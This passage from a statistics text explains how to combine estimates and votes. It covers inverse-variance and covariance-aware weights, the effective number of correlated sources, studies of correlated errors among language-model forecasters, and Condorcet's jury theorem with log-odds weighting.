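The analyst estimates τ from the excess scatter. For PCB 28, τ is about 1.7, much larger than any stated uncertainty, so the weights become more equal and NIST's share falls to 18%. The combined estimate becomes 33.6 ± 0.77.

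Koepke and colleagues also report a result of 33.6 ± 1.55 from the linear pool, which averages the laboratories' distributions as BMA with equal weights would. All six laboratories measured the same sediment, so the random-effects estimate better describes their combined knowledge. With 60 laboratories and the same scatter, the random-effects uncertainty would fall to about 0.24, but the pool's would stay near 1.55 however many laboratories took part. The manual warns that it "would be statistical malpractice" to try all the methods and keep the one that matches one's preconceptions.

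A weakness of the random-effects model is that τ is hard to estimate from a few members. For the two sources at 0 and 4, a standard estimator gives τ² = 7 and a variance of 4 for the combined mean. This variance is much larger than 0.5, but it is based on a single observed difference. Koepke and colleagues recommend this estimator mainly for ten or more results, and a Bayesian version with a prior on τ for fewer.

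Marvel and Webb combined published estimates of how much colder the ice age was. Fixing τ at zero assumes that every study, whatever its method, would have found the same number with perfect data. Under that assumption, the cooling was 90% likely to be between 4.5 and 4.8°C. With τ unknown, the 90% range was 4.8 to 5.9°C.

### Bias

Inverse-variance weighting does not account for bias. Suppose three thermometers each give readings with a variance of 0.04, but one reads 1.5°C too high on average. The weights are equal, so the combined estimate is biased upward by 0.5°C and its mean squared error is 0.013 + 0.25 = 0.263. Averaging only the two unbiased thermometers gives a mean squared error of 0.02.

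An analyst can find a fault like this by comparing the instruments, and the random-effects model roughly allows for it by treating the members' biases as independent draws centred on zero. Neither method helps if all the members are wrong in the same direction. Koepke and colleagues give the example of antibody-based laboratory tests for vitamin D, which can read persistently high or low, and point out that no procedure based on the data alone can detect such a shared bias.

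A biased estimate can, however, have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one. Multiplying the combined estimate of A, B and C by 0.9 gives a mean squared error of 0.36 + 0.01μ², which is below the original 0.444 whenever μ is between −2.9 and 2.9. This can help an analyst who has reason to expect μ to be near zero, and a normal prior centred on zero would have the same effect. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that in modern applications with many variables, some biased estimators do better than unbiased ones because their variance is smaller.

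### Gauss–Markov and errors that are not normal

The first derivation of the weights is a simple case of the *Gauss–Markov theorem* and does not use the normal distribution. The theorem states that ordinary least squares has the smallest variance among all linear unbiased estimators when the regression errors are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variances. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation makes the variances equal, and least squares then gives the inverse-variance weights. Hedayat (2018) describes the weighted mean as the best linear unbiased estimator when the variances are known.

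"Linear" means that the estimate is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that do not depend on the measured values. If the errors are normal, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than the best linear unbiased one. For other error distributions, a nonlinear unbiased estimator can have a much smaller variance.

Suppose each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1. The average of ten readings has a variance of 0.033, while the midpoint between the smallest and largest readings has a variance of 0.015. For 100 readings, the variances are 0.0033 and 0.0002. With a flat prior, Bayes' theorem gives this midpoint as the posterior mean, because each reading rules out every value more than 1 away from it and the posterior is flat over the values that remain.

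Heavy tails change the answer to the earlier puzzle too. Suppose the two sources again report 0 and 4, but their errors follow a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. If its scale is 1, multiplying the two curves gives a posterior with a mean of 2, a variance of 5 and peaks at 0.27 and 3.73. BMA gives the same mean and variance in the normal case, although here the analyst has treated the sources as independent measurements. The narrow peak at 2 therefore came from assuming normal errors, which makes a miss of four standard deviations practically impossible.

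Clemen recounts that by 1818 Pierre-Simon Laplace had derived a formula for combining two estimators, one based on least squares and the other on the order of the observations. Laplace concluded that the formula was impractical because nobody knew the distribution of the errors. This objection still applies. The midpoint of the lowest and highest readings works very well when errors have sharp limits, but very badly when they follow a Cauchy distribution. The median is a safer compromise. With normal errors and many readings, its variance is 57% larger than the average's, but one failing thermometer out of three has little effect on it.

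Hansen (2022, *Econometrica*) argued that the Gauss–Markov theorem holds without requiring estimators to be linear. *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?* (2022) replies that Hansen's version requires estimators to be unbiased in a stricter sense, which indirectly restores the linearity requirement. Lei and Wooldridge (2022), in *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?*, report that no non-linear unbiased estimator exists under the conditions of Hansen's earlier version, so dropping linearity added no estimators to compare with least squares. For example, the midpoint rule is unbiased if the errors are symmetric but biased if they are skewed. A non-linear rule gains accuracy by relying on some knowledge of the errors' shape.

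### Variances estimated from the data

So far the variances have been known, but in practice an analyst often has m readings from one instrument and n from another, and estimates each variance from the scatter of the readings. In 1959 Graybill and Deal studied the estimator that puts these estimated variances into the inverse-variance formula. They concluded that, for normal errors, m and n must both be at least 11 for this estimator to have a smaller variance than both separate averages, whatever the true variances are. Khatri and Shah later corrected this result by adding the case in which one sample has 10 readings and the other at least 19, as Kubokawa (1989) reports in *Closer Estimators of a Common Mean in the Sense of Pitman*.

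These odd numbers follow from a formula that Rubin and Weisberg, in *The variance of a linear combination of independent estimators using estimated weights*, published in 1975. Write w for the best weights, ŵ for estimated weights that are independent of the estimates, and V for the variance that the best weights would achieve. The actual variance is

$$V\left[1+\sum_i \frac{E(\hat w_i-w_i)^2}{w_i}\right]$$

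Using only the better of two instruments gives the other a weight of zero. Combining the two is therefore better only if the estimated weight is typically closer to the correct weight than zero is.

The hardest case is a noisy instrument that deserves almost no weight, because a few readings that happen to lie close together can make it look precise. If the precise instrument has m readings and the noisy one has n, more than five, the combination wins in this extreme case only if

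$$\frac{(m+1)(n-1)}{(m-1)(n-5)} \le 2$$

Eleven readings from each instrument give exactly 2, and ten from each give 2.2. The analyst does not know which instrument is the noisy one, so the condition must hold whichever one it is. If the noisy instrument has nine readings, no number of readings from the other is enough.

The condition guarantees an improvement for every possible ratio of variances, and falling slightly short of it does little harm. With ten readings from each of two instruments, the combined estimate has 55% of the variance of either average if the instruments are equally precise, and in the worst case its variance is less than 1% above that of the better average. Kubokawa shows that with at least five readings each, the combined estimate is closer to the truth than either average at least half the time, a weaker criterion that doesn't measure the size of the errors. Hedayat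 reports that Norwood and Hinkelmann extended Graybill and Deal's result to more than two estimates in 1977.

Knowing which instrument is more precise can improve on these weights. The octane inspectors know that the laboratory is more precise than the handheld device, so if the laboratory's estimated variance is larger, that must be due to chance. Steland and Chang list several estimators that use this knowledge and always do at least as well as Graybill and Deal's.

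The formula from 1975 requires the estimated weights to be independent of the estimates. This holds for normally distributed readings, because the average of a sample is independent of its scatter, but not for proportions. Suppose many clinics each treat 20 patients with a drug that causes a side effect in 20% of people. One clinic sees 2 cases and another sees 6. Their estimated variances are 0.0045 and 0.0105, so the clinic with the low rate gets 70% of the weight and the combined rate is 16%, although the plain average is 20%. Adding more clinics does not remove this bias, because each clinic that finds a low rate by chance also looks more precise.

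Guerre and Wang (2026) analyse this bias in general in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights* and show that it limits how many estimates an analyst can combine while ignoring the errors in the weights. Adding estimates shrinks the standard error but not the bias, so eventually a confidence interval excludes the true value. One remedy is to split each sample and use one part for the estimate and the other for the weight, which makes the two independent but leaves less data for each. Weights fitted to the estimators' past performance have further problems of the same kind.

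## Combining correlated estimates of one quantity

Inverse-variance weights give the smallest variance only if the members' errors are uncorrelated. If the errors are correlated, the variance of a weighted average also depends on the covariance between each pair of members. This changes the best weights, and some can even be negative.

### Weights from the whole covariance matrix

Let S be the table of error covariances, with each member's own variance on the diagonal and the covariance between members i and j in row i, column j. If the members are unbiased and the weights sum to one, the weighted average has variance

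$$\text{Var} = \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j S_{ij} = w^{\top} S\, w$$

The method from the independent case still works. Moving a tiny amount of weight δ from member j to member i changes the variance by 2δ(cᵢ − cⱼ), where cᵢ is the covariance between member i's error and the error of the weighted average. At the minimum no such move can help, so cᵢ is the same for every member. In matrix form this means Sw = c**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Solving for w and scaling the weights to sum to one gives the covariance-aware weights:

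$$w = \frac{S^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}S^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}S^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

If all the covariances are zero, these weights are the inverse-variance weights. Inverse-variance weights also sum to one, so they are candidates in the minimisation and can never give a lower variance than the covariance-aware weights. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Designing Independent Variation*, uses the covariance-aware weights to combine estimates from price experiments in different regions, and points out that investors solve the same problem when they look for the least risky portfolio of shares.

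Winkler obtained the same weights from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that the errors are jointly normal with mean zero and a known covariance matrix S, and that the prior on the quantity μ is flat. The posterior is then

$$p(\mu \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu\mathbf{1})^{\top}S^{-1}(x-\mu\mathbf{1})\right)$$

As in the independent case, the posterior is normal, with mean wᵀx, using the weights above, and variance 1/(**1**ᵀS⁻¹**1**). The derivation uses one joint distribution for all the members, so it does not assume that they are conditionally independent given the truth. It does require the correct matrix S, which an analyst usually has to estimate from past errors.

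The weights minimise squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Wang and colleagues report that Elliott and Timmermann (2004) found that, under other loss functions, the best weights depend strongly on how lopsided the loss is and how skewed the errors are.

### Two forecasts

Bates and Granger derived the weights for two forecasts, and Newbold and Granger extended them to larger numbers in 1974. If the forecasts have error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and error correlation ρ, the weight on the second is

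$$w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The table uses standard deviations of 1 and 2. Inverse-variance weights are 0.8 and 0.2 whatever the correlation.

| Error correlation ρ | Best weight on the first | Best weight on the second | Variance with the best weights | Variance with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
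|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.8 | 1.31 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.33 | 1.41 |

The first forecast alone has a variance of 1. With inverse-variance weights, the combination has a variance above 1 once the correlation ρ between the errors exceeds 0.31, although the formula for independent errors still gives 0.8.

The negative weights are easier to understand if the combination is written as the first estimate plus a share of the gap between the two:

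$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2 = x_1 + w_2\,(x_2-x_1)$$

The gap between the two estimates depends only on their errors, because the true value cancels out. Suppose the second estimate's standard error is twice the first's. If the errors are independent and the second estimate is higher, the first is probably too low and should be moved towards the second. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is uncorrelated with the first estimate's error, so the second estimate gets no weight. At a correlation of 0.8, the second estimate tends to err in the same direction as the first but by more. If the second is higher, the first is probably too high and should be moved away from the second. The best correction is a third of the gap, so estimates of 10 and 13 combine to 9.

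Suppose two thermometers are in sunshine, and the second has a worse shield, so the sun always warms it exactly twice as much as the first. Neither has any other error. If they read 21°C and 22°C, the one-degree gap is the first thermometer's error, so the air is at 20°C. The errors have a correlation of 1, and 2 × 21 − 22 gives the exact temperature.

With the best weights, strong correlation therefore need not increase the combined variance. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) states that one weight is negative when ρ exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. The combined variance is highest when ρ equals this ratio, and even then it only equals the better member's variance, a result that the university notes *Combination of Forecasts* call "Diversification Pays". When two members are equally precise, the ratio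 is 1, so the weights stay at one half each, the variance is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and any increase in correlation raises it.

The gain from a negative weight shrinks quickly if the true correlation is lower than assumed. An analyst who uses the weights for ρ = 0.8 gets a variance of 0.8 if the true correlation is 0.8, 0.98 if it is 0.7 and 1.33 if it is 0.5. Below about 0.69, ignoring the second forecast gives a lower variance.

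Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, applied the formula to quarterly forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) from four large econometric models, covering 1971 to 1982. The 48 correlations between pairs of models' errors, across two measures of GNP and four forecast horizons, were all between 0.82 and 0.96. In one extreme case, where they estimated the covariance matrix from only five earlier forecasts, the weights ranged from −2.36 to 3.36. The four models forecast growth of 3.3% to 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%, and actual growth was 6.8%.

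Their figures suggest that negative weights would have helped little even with a well-estimated matrix. For nominal GNP a year ahead, the mean squared errors of two of the models were 44.7 for DRI and 63.9 for Wharton, and their errors had a correlation of 0.88. This correlation is higher than the ratio of the standard deviations, about 0.84, so the weight on Wharton should be negative, about −0.16. That lowers the error variance by less than 1% compared with using DRI alone.

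A combined estimate can fall outside the range of its members even when the covariance matrix is right. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that if forecasters use different information accurately, a rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts is never efficient in practice. The combined estimate falls outside the range in the earlier example of two people who share a prior and whose data are each as precise as that prior. If the prior mean is 0 and both people report 3, each must have seen data pointing to 6. The prior and the two sets of data get equal weight, so the combined estimate is (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4.

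The covariance-aware formula gives the same answer if the prior mean is included as a third member. Each report gets a weight of 2/3 and the prior mean gets −1/3, because both reports already include it.

### Estimators A, B and C with a shared error

Estimators A, B and C from the previous section have error variances of 1, 1 and 4. Suppose the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both use the same data source, while C's errors remain independent.

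| Weights | A, B, C | Variance according to the independence formula | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance | 0.444, 0.444, 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.800 |
| Covariance-aware | 0.404, 0.404, 0.192 | – | 0.768 |

Suppose estimates A and B each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and estimate C is independent of both with a variance of 4. The average of A and B has a variance of 0.95, only slightly lower than that of either alone. Accounting for the correlation gives C more weight because it is the only other source of independent information. If the three estimates are 10, 11 and 14, the combined value rises from 10.9 to 11.2.

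Correcting the weights lowers the true variance by only 4%, whereas the independence formula understates the variance by 44%. An analyst who trusts the formula's variance of 0.444 reports a 95% interval that contains the true value only 86% of the time. The main harm is therefore overconfidence. An analyst who keeps the old weights but calculates the variance of the combined estimate from the full covariance matrix avoids nearly all the harm.

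The weights matter more when strongly correlated members differ in precision. In the two-forecast example with ρ = 0.8, the combined forecast had a variance of 1.31 under inverse-variance weights and 0.8 under the best weights.

Correlation also affects which estimator is worth adding. If an analyst already has A and can add only one more, adding B gives a combined variance of 0.95. Adding C, which has four times the variance but is independent of A, gives 0.8.

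### The effective number

Suppose that n members all have error variance σ² and every pair has error correlation ρ. By symmetry, the best weights are equal. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances σ² and n(n − 1) covariances ρσ², divided by n²:

$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

An average of m independent members would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

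$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n goes to zero and ρσ² remains. The effective number therefore never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

| Error correlation | 3 members | 10 members | 30 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derive the effective number by equating variances in this way. They call the upper bounds "remarkably low" and find that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. At a correlation of 0.5, a second source lowers the variance from 1 to 0.75, while an eleventh lowers it only from 0.55 to 0.545.

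The ceiling arises because the members share part of their error. If each member's error is a common part with variance ρσ² plus an independent part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², averaging reduces only the independent parts, so the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ². Cadahia Delgado derives the same floor for price experiments in several regions that are all affected by one shock, such as a competitor's national price cut. The floor exists because the common part enters every member's error equally. In the sunshine example the common part enters unequally, and unequal weights can remove it.

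When pairs of members have different correlations, the formula with the average correlation still gives the exact effective number for a simple average of equally precise members. With the best weights, the effective number is at least this large. For example, if two members have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent of both, the average correlation is 0.3. The simple average is then equivalent to 1.88 independent members, and the average with the best weights is equivalent to 2.05.

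Averaging negatively correlated estimators can also give a more accurate result than averaging the same number of independent ones, because their errors partly cancel. In Minka's example of the three circles, the errors had a correlation of −0.25. The average of three estimators with that correlation would be as accurate as the average of six independent ones.

When two forecasts differ in precision, a strong positive correlation between them can also make the formula give an implausibly high precision. For standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.99, it gives a variance of 0.077, equivalent to averaging 13 independent forecasts as precise as the better one. At a correlation of 0.999, the equivalent number is about 126. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, confirm that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little,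 but warn that the formula gives bizarre results as the error covariance matrix approaches singularity, which happens when one expert's error is almost an exact linear combination of the others'.

Some authors use the same term for a different quantity. An earlier analysis by Cadahia Delgado treated fifteen supermarket price zones as 4.46 effective zones, using a measure based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. When all the correlations are equal, this measure equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²). For ten members with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 3.1 instead of 1.8, so it overstates how much averaging reduces the error.

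Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect high correlations between experts' judgments in several fields, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Their model explains why such figures are common. Suppose two judges see the same four unrelated cues and make no random errors. One gives the cues weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the other gives them 30%, 10%, 40% and 20%. The weights are uncorrelated, but the judgments have a correlation of 0.83 because both judges spread their attention over the same cues.

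These are correlations between judgments, which are high partly because good judges follow the truth, so an analyst cannot treat them as error correlations. Broomell and Budescu also describe a formula by Hogarth that does use correlations between judgments. If r is the average correlation between n judges, the squared correlation of their average with the truth is n/(1 + (n − 1)r) times that of a single judge. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of advertising pages, and r was 0.60. By this formula, the squared correlation for their average was 1.6 times that of one person.

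### Thirty copies of one language model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures how much averaging helps when the estimates come from copies of the same AI model. It uses Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The main data set has 529 questions with answers from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰.

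The study tested 15 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Teams of 2 to 30 copies of one model got the same prompt. Each model answered each question about 350 times, giving 2.51 million answers in total before any copy saw another's. The error of an answer is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value, so an error of 2 means the estimate is a hundred times too high. The team's answer is the geometric mean of its members' answers, so the team's error is the arithmetic mean of their errors.

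They split the error of copy k on question j into three parts:

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's average error over all the questions, c_j is the additional error that all its copies tend to make on question j, and u_jk is the copy's own random deviation. If c_j has variance A across the questions and u_jk has an average variance of B, a team of N copies has an expected squared error of

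$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

Averaging reduces only the last term. The same holds for the median and for any other rule where adding a constant to every member's answer adds the same constant to the team's.

Given the question, the copies were in effect independent samples. When each copy's error was measured against the average error on that question in the same run, the correlations between teammates were only −0.010 to +0.032. Real teams also did almost exactly as well as teams assembled at random from each question's answers.

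Across questions, the errors of two copies had a median correlation of A/(A + B) = 0.906. This correlation determines the effective number, so thirty copies were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

The two results are compatible. Suppose that a model's answers are typically a hundred times too high on one question and ten times too low on another, with each copy varying around those levels by a factor of two. On the first question, seeing one copy land above the model's usual answer does not help predict whether the next copy will. But someone who knows the true answer and sees one copy overshoot by a factor of a hundred can predict that the next will overshoot by about as much. The copies are independent given the question and the model's usual error on it, but not conditionally independent given the truth. In practice nobody knows the usual error, because finding it requires the true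 answer.

The term c_j is a bias for a single question and a shared random error over many questions, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases. The previous section's warning that data cannot reveal a bias shared by all the members therefore applies here too, even when 350 answers agree closely.

Compared with a single copy, teams of thirty reduced the average size of the error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. The researchers capped each error at five orders of magnitude so that a few absurd answers would not dominate these figures. To estimate what averaging could achieve without the shared error, they gave each error a random sign and kept its size. With random signs, teams of thirty would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

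The correlation was 0.887 on a second set of 500 questions, from the Science Olympiad, and 0.763 on 15 questions about counting objects in containers. On the counting questions, one model's teams reduced its error by 21.7%, the largest gain in the study, but the figure is imprecise because there were so few questions.

Debate among the copies did not remove their shared error. After three rounds, the spread of answers in teams of five had fallen by 93%, but A had changed by less than 1%. For 12 of the 15 models, three or more of the five copies ended up with the same number on at least half of the questions. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident without good reason.

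Lowering the correlation between a team's members does not always reduce the team's error. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the spread of answers more than fourfold but hardly changed team error. For example, if thirty copies share an error variance A of 0.9, and the variance B specific to each copy rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the effective number of copies rises from 1.1 to 1.9. Yet the team's error variance rises slightly, from 0.903 to 0.930. The effective number is the ratio of one member's error variance to the team's, so it can rise because the members get worse.

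Different models share much of their error too. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, which would make thirty different models worth about 1.65 independent ones. The models tend to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. This shared tendency explains only about 17% of A, and the models' average errors on each question remained strongly correlated after the researchers removed it. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the models' common error, which changed by about 5% when the researchers removed the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers.

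Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered error by 6.6% compared with teams of five copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, team error had a correlation of 0.98 with the members' average error and only −0.10 with the average error correlation between them, so accuracy mattered far more than diversity in this group. The mixtures weighted all members equally, so they do not show how well covariance-aware weights would have done.

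These results are for fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off. A model that reasons at length or looks up facts could make different errors on each question, and Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test such models.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured error correlations between models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of yes for 568 yes-or-no Metaculus forecasting questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

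The three pairwise error correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed the 27% of questions where all three models were almost certain and right. The average correlation then rose slightly, to 0.78.

By the formula above, three members with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. The individual models had *Brier scores* (the average squared error of a probability forecast) between 0.161 and 0.183. The published biases and correlations imply that an equal average of the three would score about 0.150, which is 7% better than the best model's score but far worse than the Metaculus community's 0.084.

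The correlation alone does not support Spiro's conclusion that the models work as "a single oracle with noise", because each error contains the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a true probability of one half, and their forecasts deviate from it independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to each error and the forecasters' own mistakes add only 0.01, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96 although their mistakes are independent.

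The average covariance between two models' errors is about 0.125. The community's score, about 0.084, includes all the error due to chance in the outcomes, so chance can account for at most that much of the covariance. At least about a third of the covariance is therefore error that a better-informed forecaster could have avoided. Some of this error may come from missing information, since the community could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models answered from a title and description. The models also overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a shared bias that averaging cannot remove.

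Spiro compares the models' error correlation with that of human forecasters, which earlier research typically puts at 0.1 to 0.3. Because of the outcome term, this comparison is valid only if both figures come from the same kind of error and similar questions. The outcome term belongs in the calculation of the effective number, because averaging cannot remove it from the Brier score, but it should not count as evidence of similarity between the models.

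People who consult the same models could pick up the models' errors, which would make a human crowd less useful as a separate source. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the shift was not statistically significant after Spiro accounted for both the forecasts and the answers moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the result is weak evidence that the crowd's errors have stayed separate from the models'.

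## Combining votes, independent and correlated

Unlike a numerical estimate, a vote on a yes-or-no question can't be nearly right. Jurors vote on guilt, doctors on whether a patient has an infection, and AI developers often ask several language models to judge whether an answer is acceptable. The weight each vote should get and the confidence the combined result deserves both depend on whether the voters make their mistakes independently.

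### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first theorem on this subject in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version with two premises:

- *Competence*: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2.
- *Independence*: knowing whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is.

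If both conditions hold, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The group size is assumed to be odd to avoid ties.

Two new voters can change the result only if the existing voters are split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. When p is above 1/2, the newcomers correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one, by a factor of p/(1 − p). For a group of n = 2m + 1 voters, the net gain in the probability of a correct majority is

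$$P_{n+2}-P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

This is positive if p is above 1/2 and negative if p is below it. When p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 by the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes converges to p.

| Probability that one voter is right | 5 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
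| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.92 | over 0.9999 |

Even voters who are right only 51% of the time produce a correct majority 98% of the time if there are 10,001 of them.

A simple majority gives every judge the same weight, so it can be less accurate than the best judge alone. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time, four others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.0% of the time.

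### Log-odds weights

Bayes' theorem gives the best weights. Let the true answer T be +1 for yes or −1 for no, and let vᵢ be judge i's vote, coded the same way. Suppose that judge i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true, and that the votes are conditionally independent given the truth. The likelihood of all the votes is then a product with one factor per judge, and the posterior odds are

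$$\frac{P(T=+1\mid v)}{P(T=-1\mid v)} = \frac{P(T=+1)}{P(T=-1)}\;\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{v_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_i v_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The best decision is yes if this total is positive and no if it is negative. The log-odds weight is 0 for a judge who guesses at random, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. A judge who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, because the opposite of that judge's vote is right 60% of the time.

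Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied this problem for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also derived the weights for independent voters and even prior odds, then considered voters who are not independent. When independent voters are equally good, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to a simple majority.

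Computer scientists call the same rule *naive Bayes* when the votes are features of an object, such as the words in an email that may be spam. "Naive" refers to the assumption that the features are independent once the class is known. Naive Bayes can also account for a judge who recognises one answer better than the other. Suppose a judge flags 90% of toxic comments but also 40% of harmless ones. A flag adds ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 to the log odds that the comment is toxic, while no flag adds ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, so the absence of a flag is stronger evidence than a flag.

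For a question with k possible answers, the weight of a judge with accuracy p becomes ln[(k − 1)p/(1 − p)] if the judge's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Agreement between judges is therefore stronger evidence when there are ten possible answers than when there are two, as long as the judges do not all favour the same wrong answer.

These weights are very different from the BMA weights. For the two classifiers discussed earlier, which got 95 and 94 cases right out of 100, BMA weighted the better one 17 to 1. The log-odds weights are 2.94 and 2.75, a ratio of 1.07. Both methods use the classifiers' records, but a BMA weight measures how likely it is that a classifier's rule produced the labels, whereas a log-odds weight measures how far to trust its vote.

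### Why independent judges agree

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors agree in 82% of cases: both are right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. Two judges who toss coins agree in only 50% of cases. Good judges agree often because both are usually right, so frequent agreement alone does not show that they influence each other or share a source.

The votes of the two good judges are strongly correlated (0.64 if yes and no are equally common), but their errors are uncorrelated. An analyst who wants to know whether judges are independent therefore needs cases with a known answer, to measure how often both are wrong. For these two judges, that would be 1% of the time if they were independent and 10% if one copied the other. When the two agree, they are right 98.8% of the time if they are independent, but only 90% if one is a copy, because the copy's vote adds no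 information.

### One strong judge against four weaker ones

Suppose that a judge who is right 90% of the time votes no, and four judges who are right 70% of the time vote yes. The prior odds are equal. If all five are independent given the truth, the odds for yes are

$$\frac{(0.7/0.3)^4}{0.9/0.1} = \frac{29.6}{9} = 3.29$$

which is a probability of 0.77. If the four are copies of one another, they provide only one vote, and the odds are 2.33/9 = 0.26, or a probability of 0.21. The same five votes thus support opposite decisions.

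Far less than complete copying is enough to change the decision. Suppose that the four judges all repeat one member's vote in a share c of cases and vote independently in the rest. The odds for yes are then

$$\frac{0.7\,c + 0.7^4(1-c)}{9\,\big[0.3\,c + 0.3^4(1-c)\big]}$$

| Share of cases with copying | Probability that the four are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
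| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.21 |

The decision changes once the four judges copy one another in about 8% of cases. Four independent judges who are each 70% accurate are all wrong in only 0.8% of cases, so copying can cause most of their unanimous errors even when it is rare.

The choice of weights affects how often the group is right. With independent judges, the log-odds rule follows the best judge unless all four others disagree, and it is right 91.7% of the time. If the four are perfect copies of one another, they always outvote the best judge under the same weights, and accuracy falls to 70%, below the 90% the best judge would achieve alone.

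### How much correlation a majority can tolerate

Krishna Ladha, a political scientist, extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992. If n voters are each right with probability p and their errors have an average correlation ρ, the share of correct votes has mean p. Its variance follows from the earlier formula for an average of correlated estimates, with p(1 − p) as the variance of a single vote. If the average correlation falls to zero as the group grows, the share of correct votes still settles at p, and a large majority is still almost certain to be right. Ladha also showed that a majority does better than a single voter if the average correlation is below a limit. For large groups, a limit of this kind follows from Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance to bound how often a quantity falls far below its mean:

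$$\rho \le \left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{p}\right)^2$$

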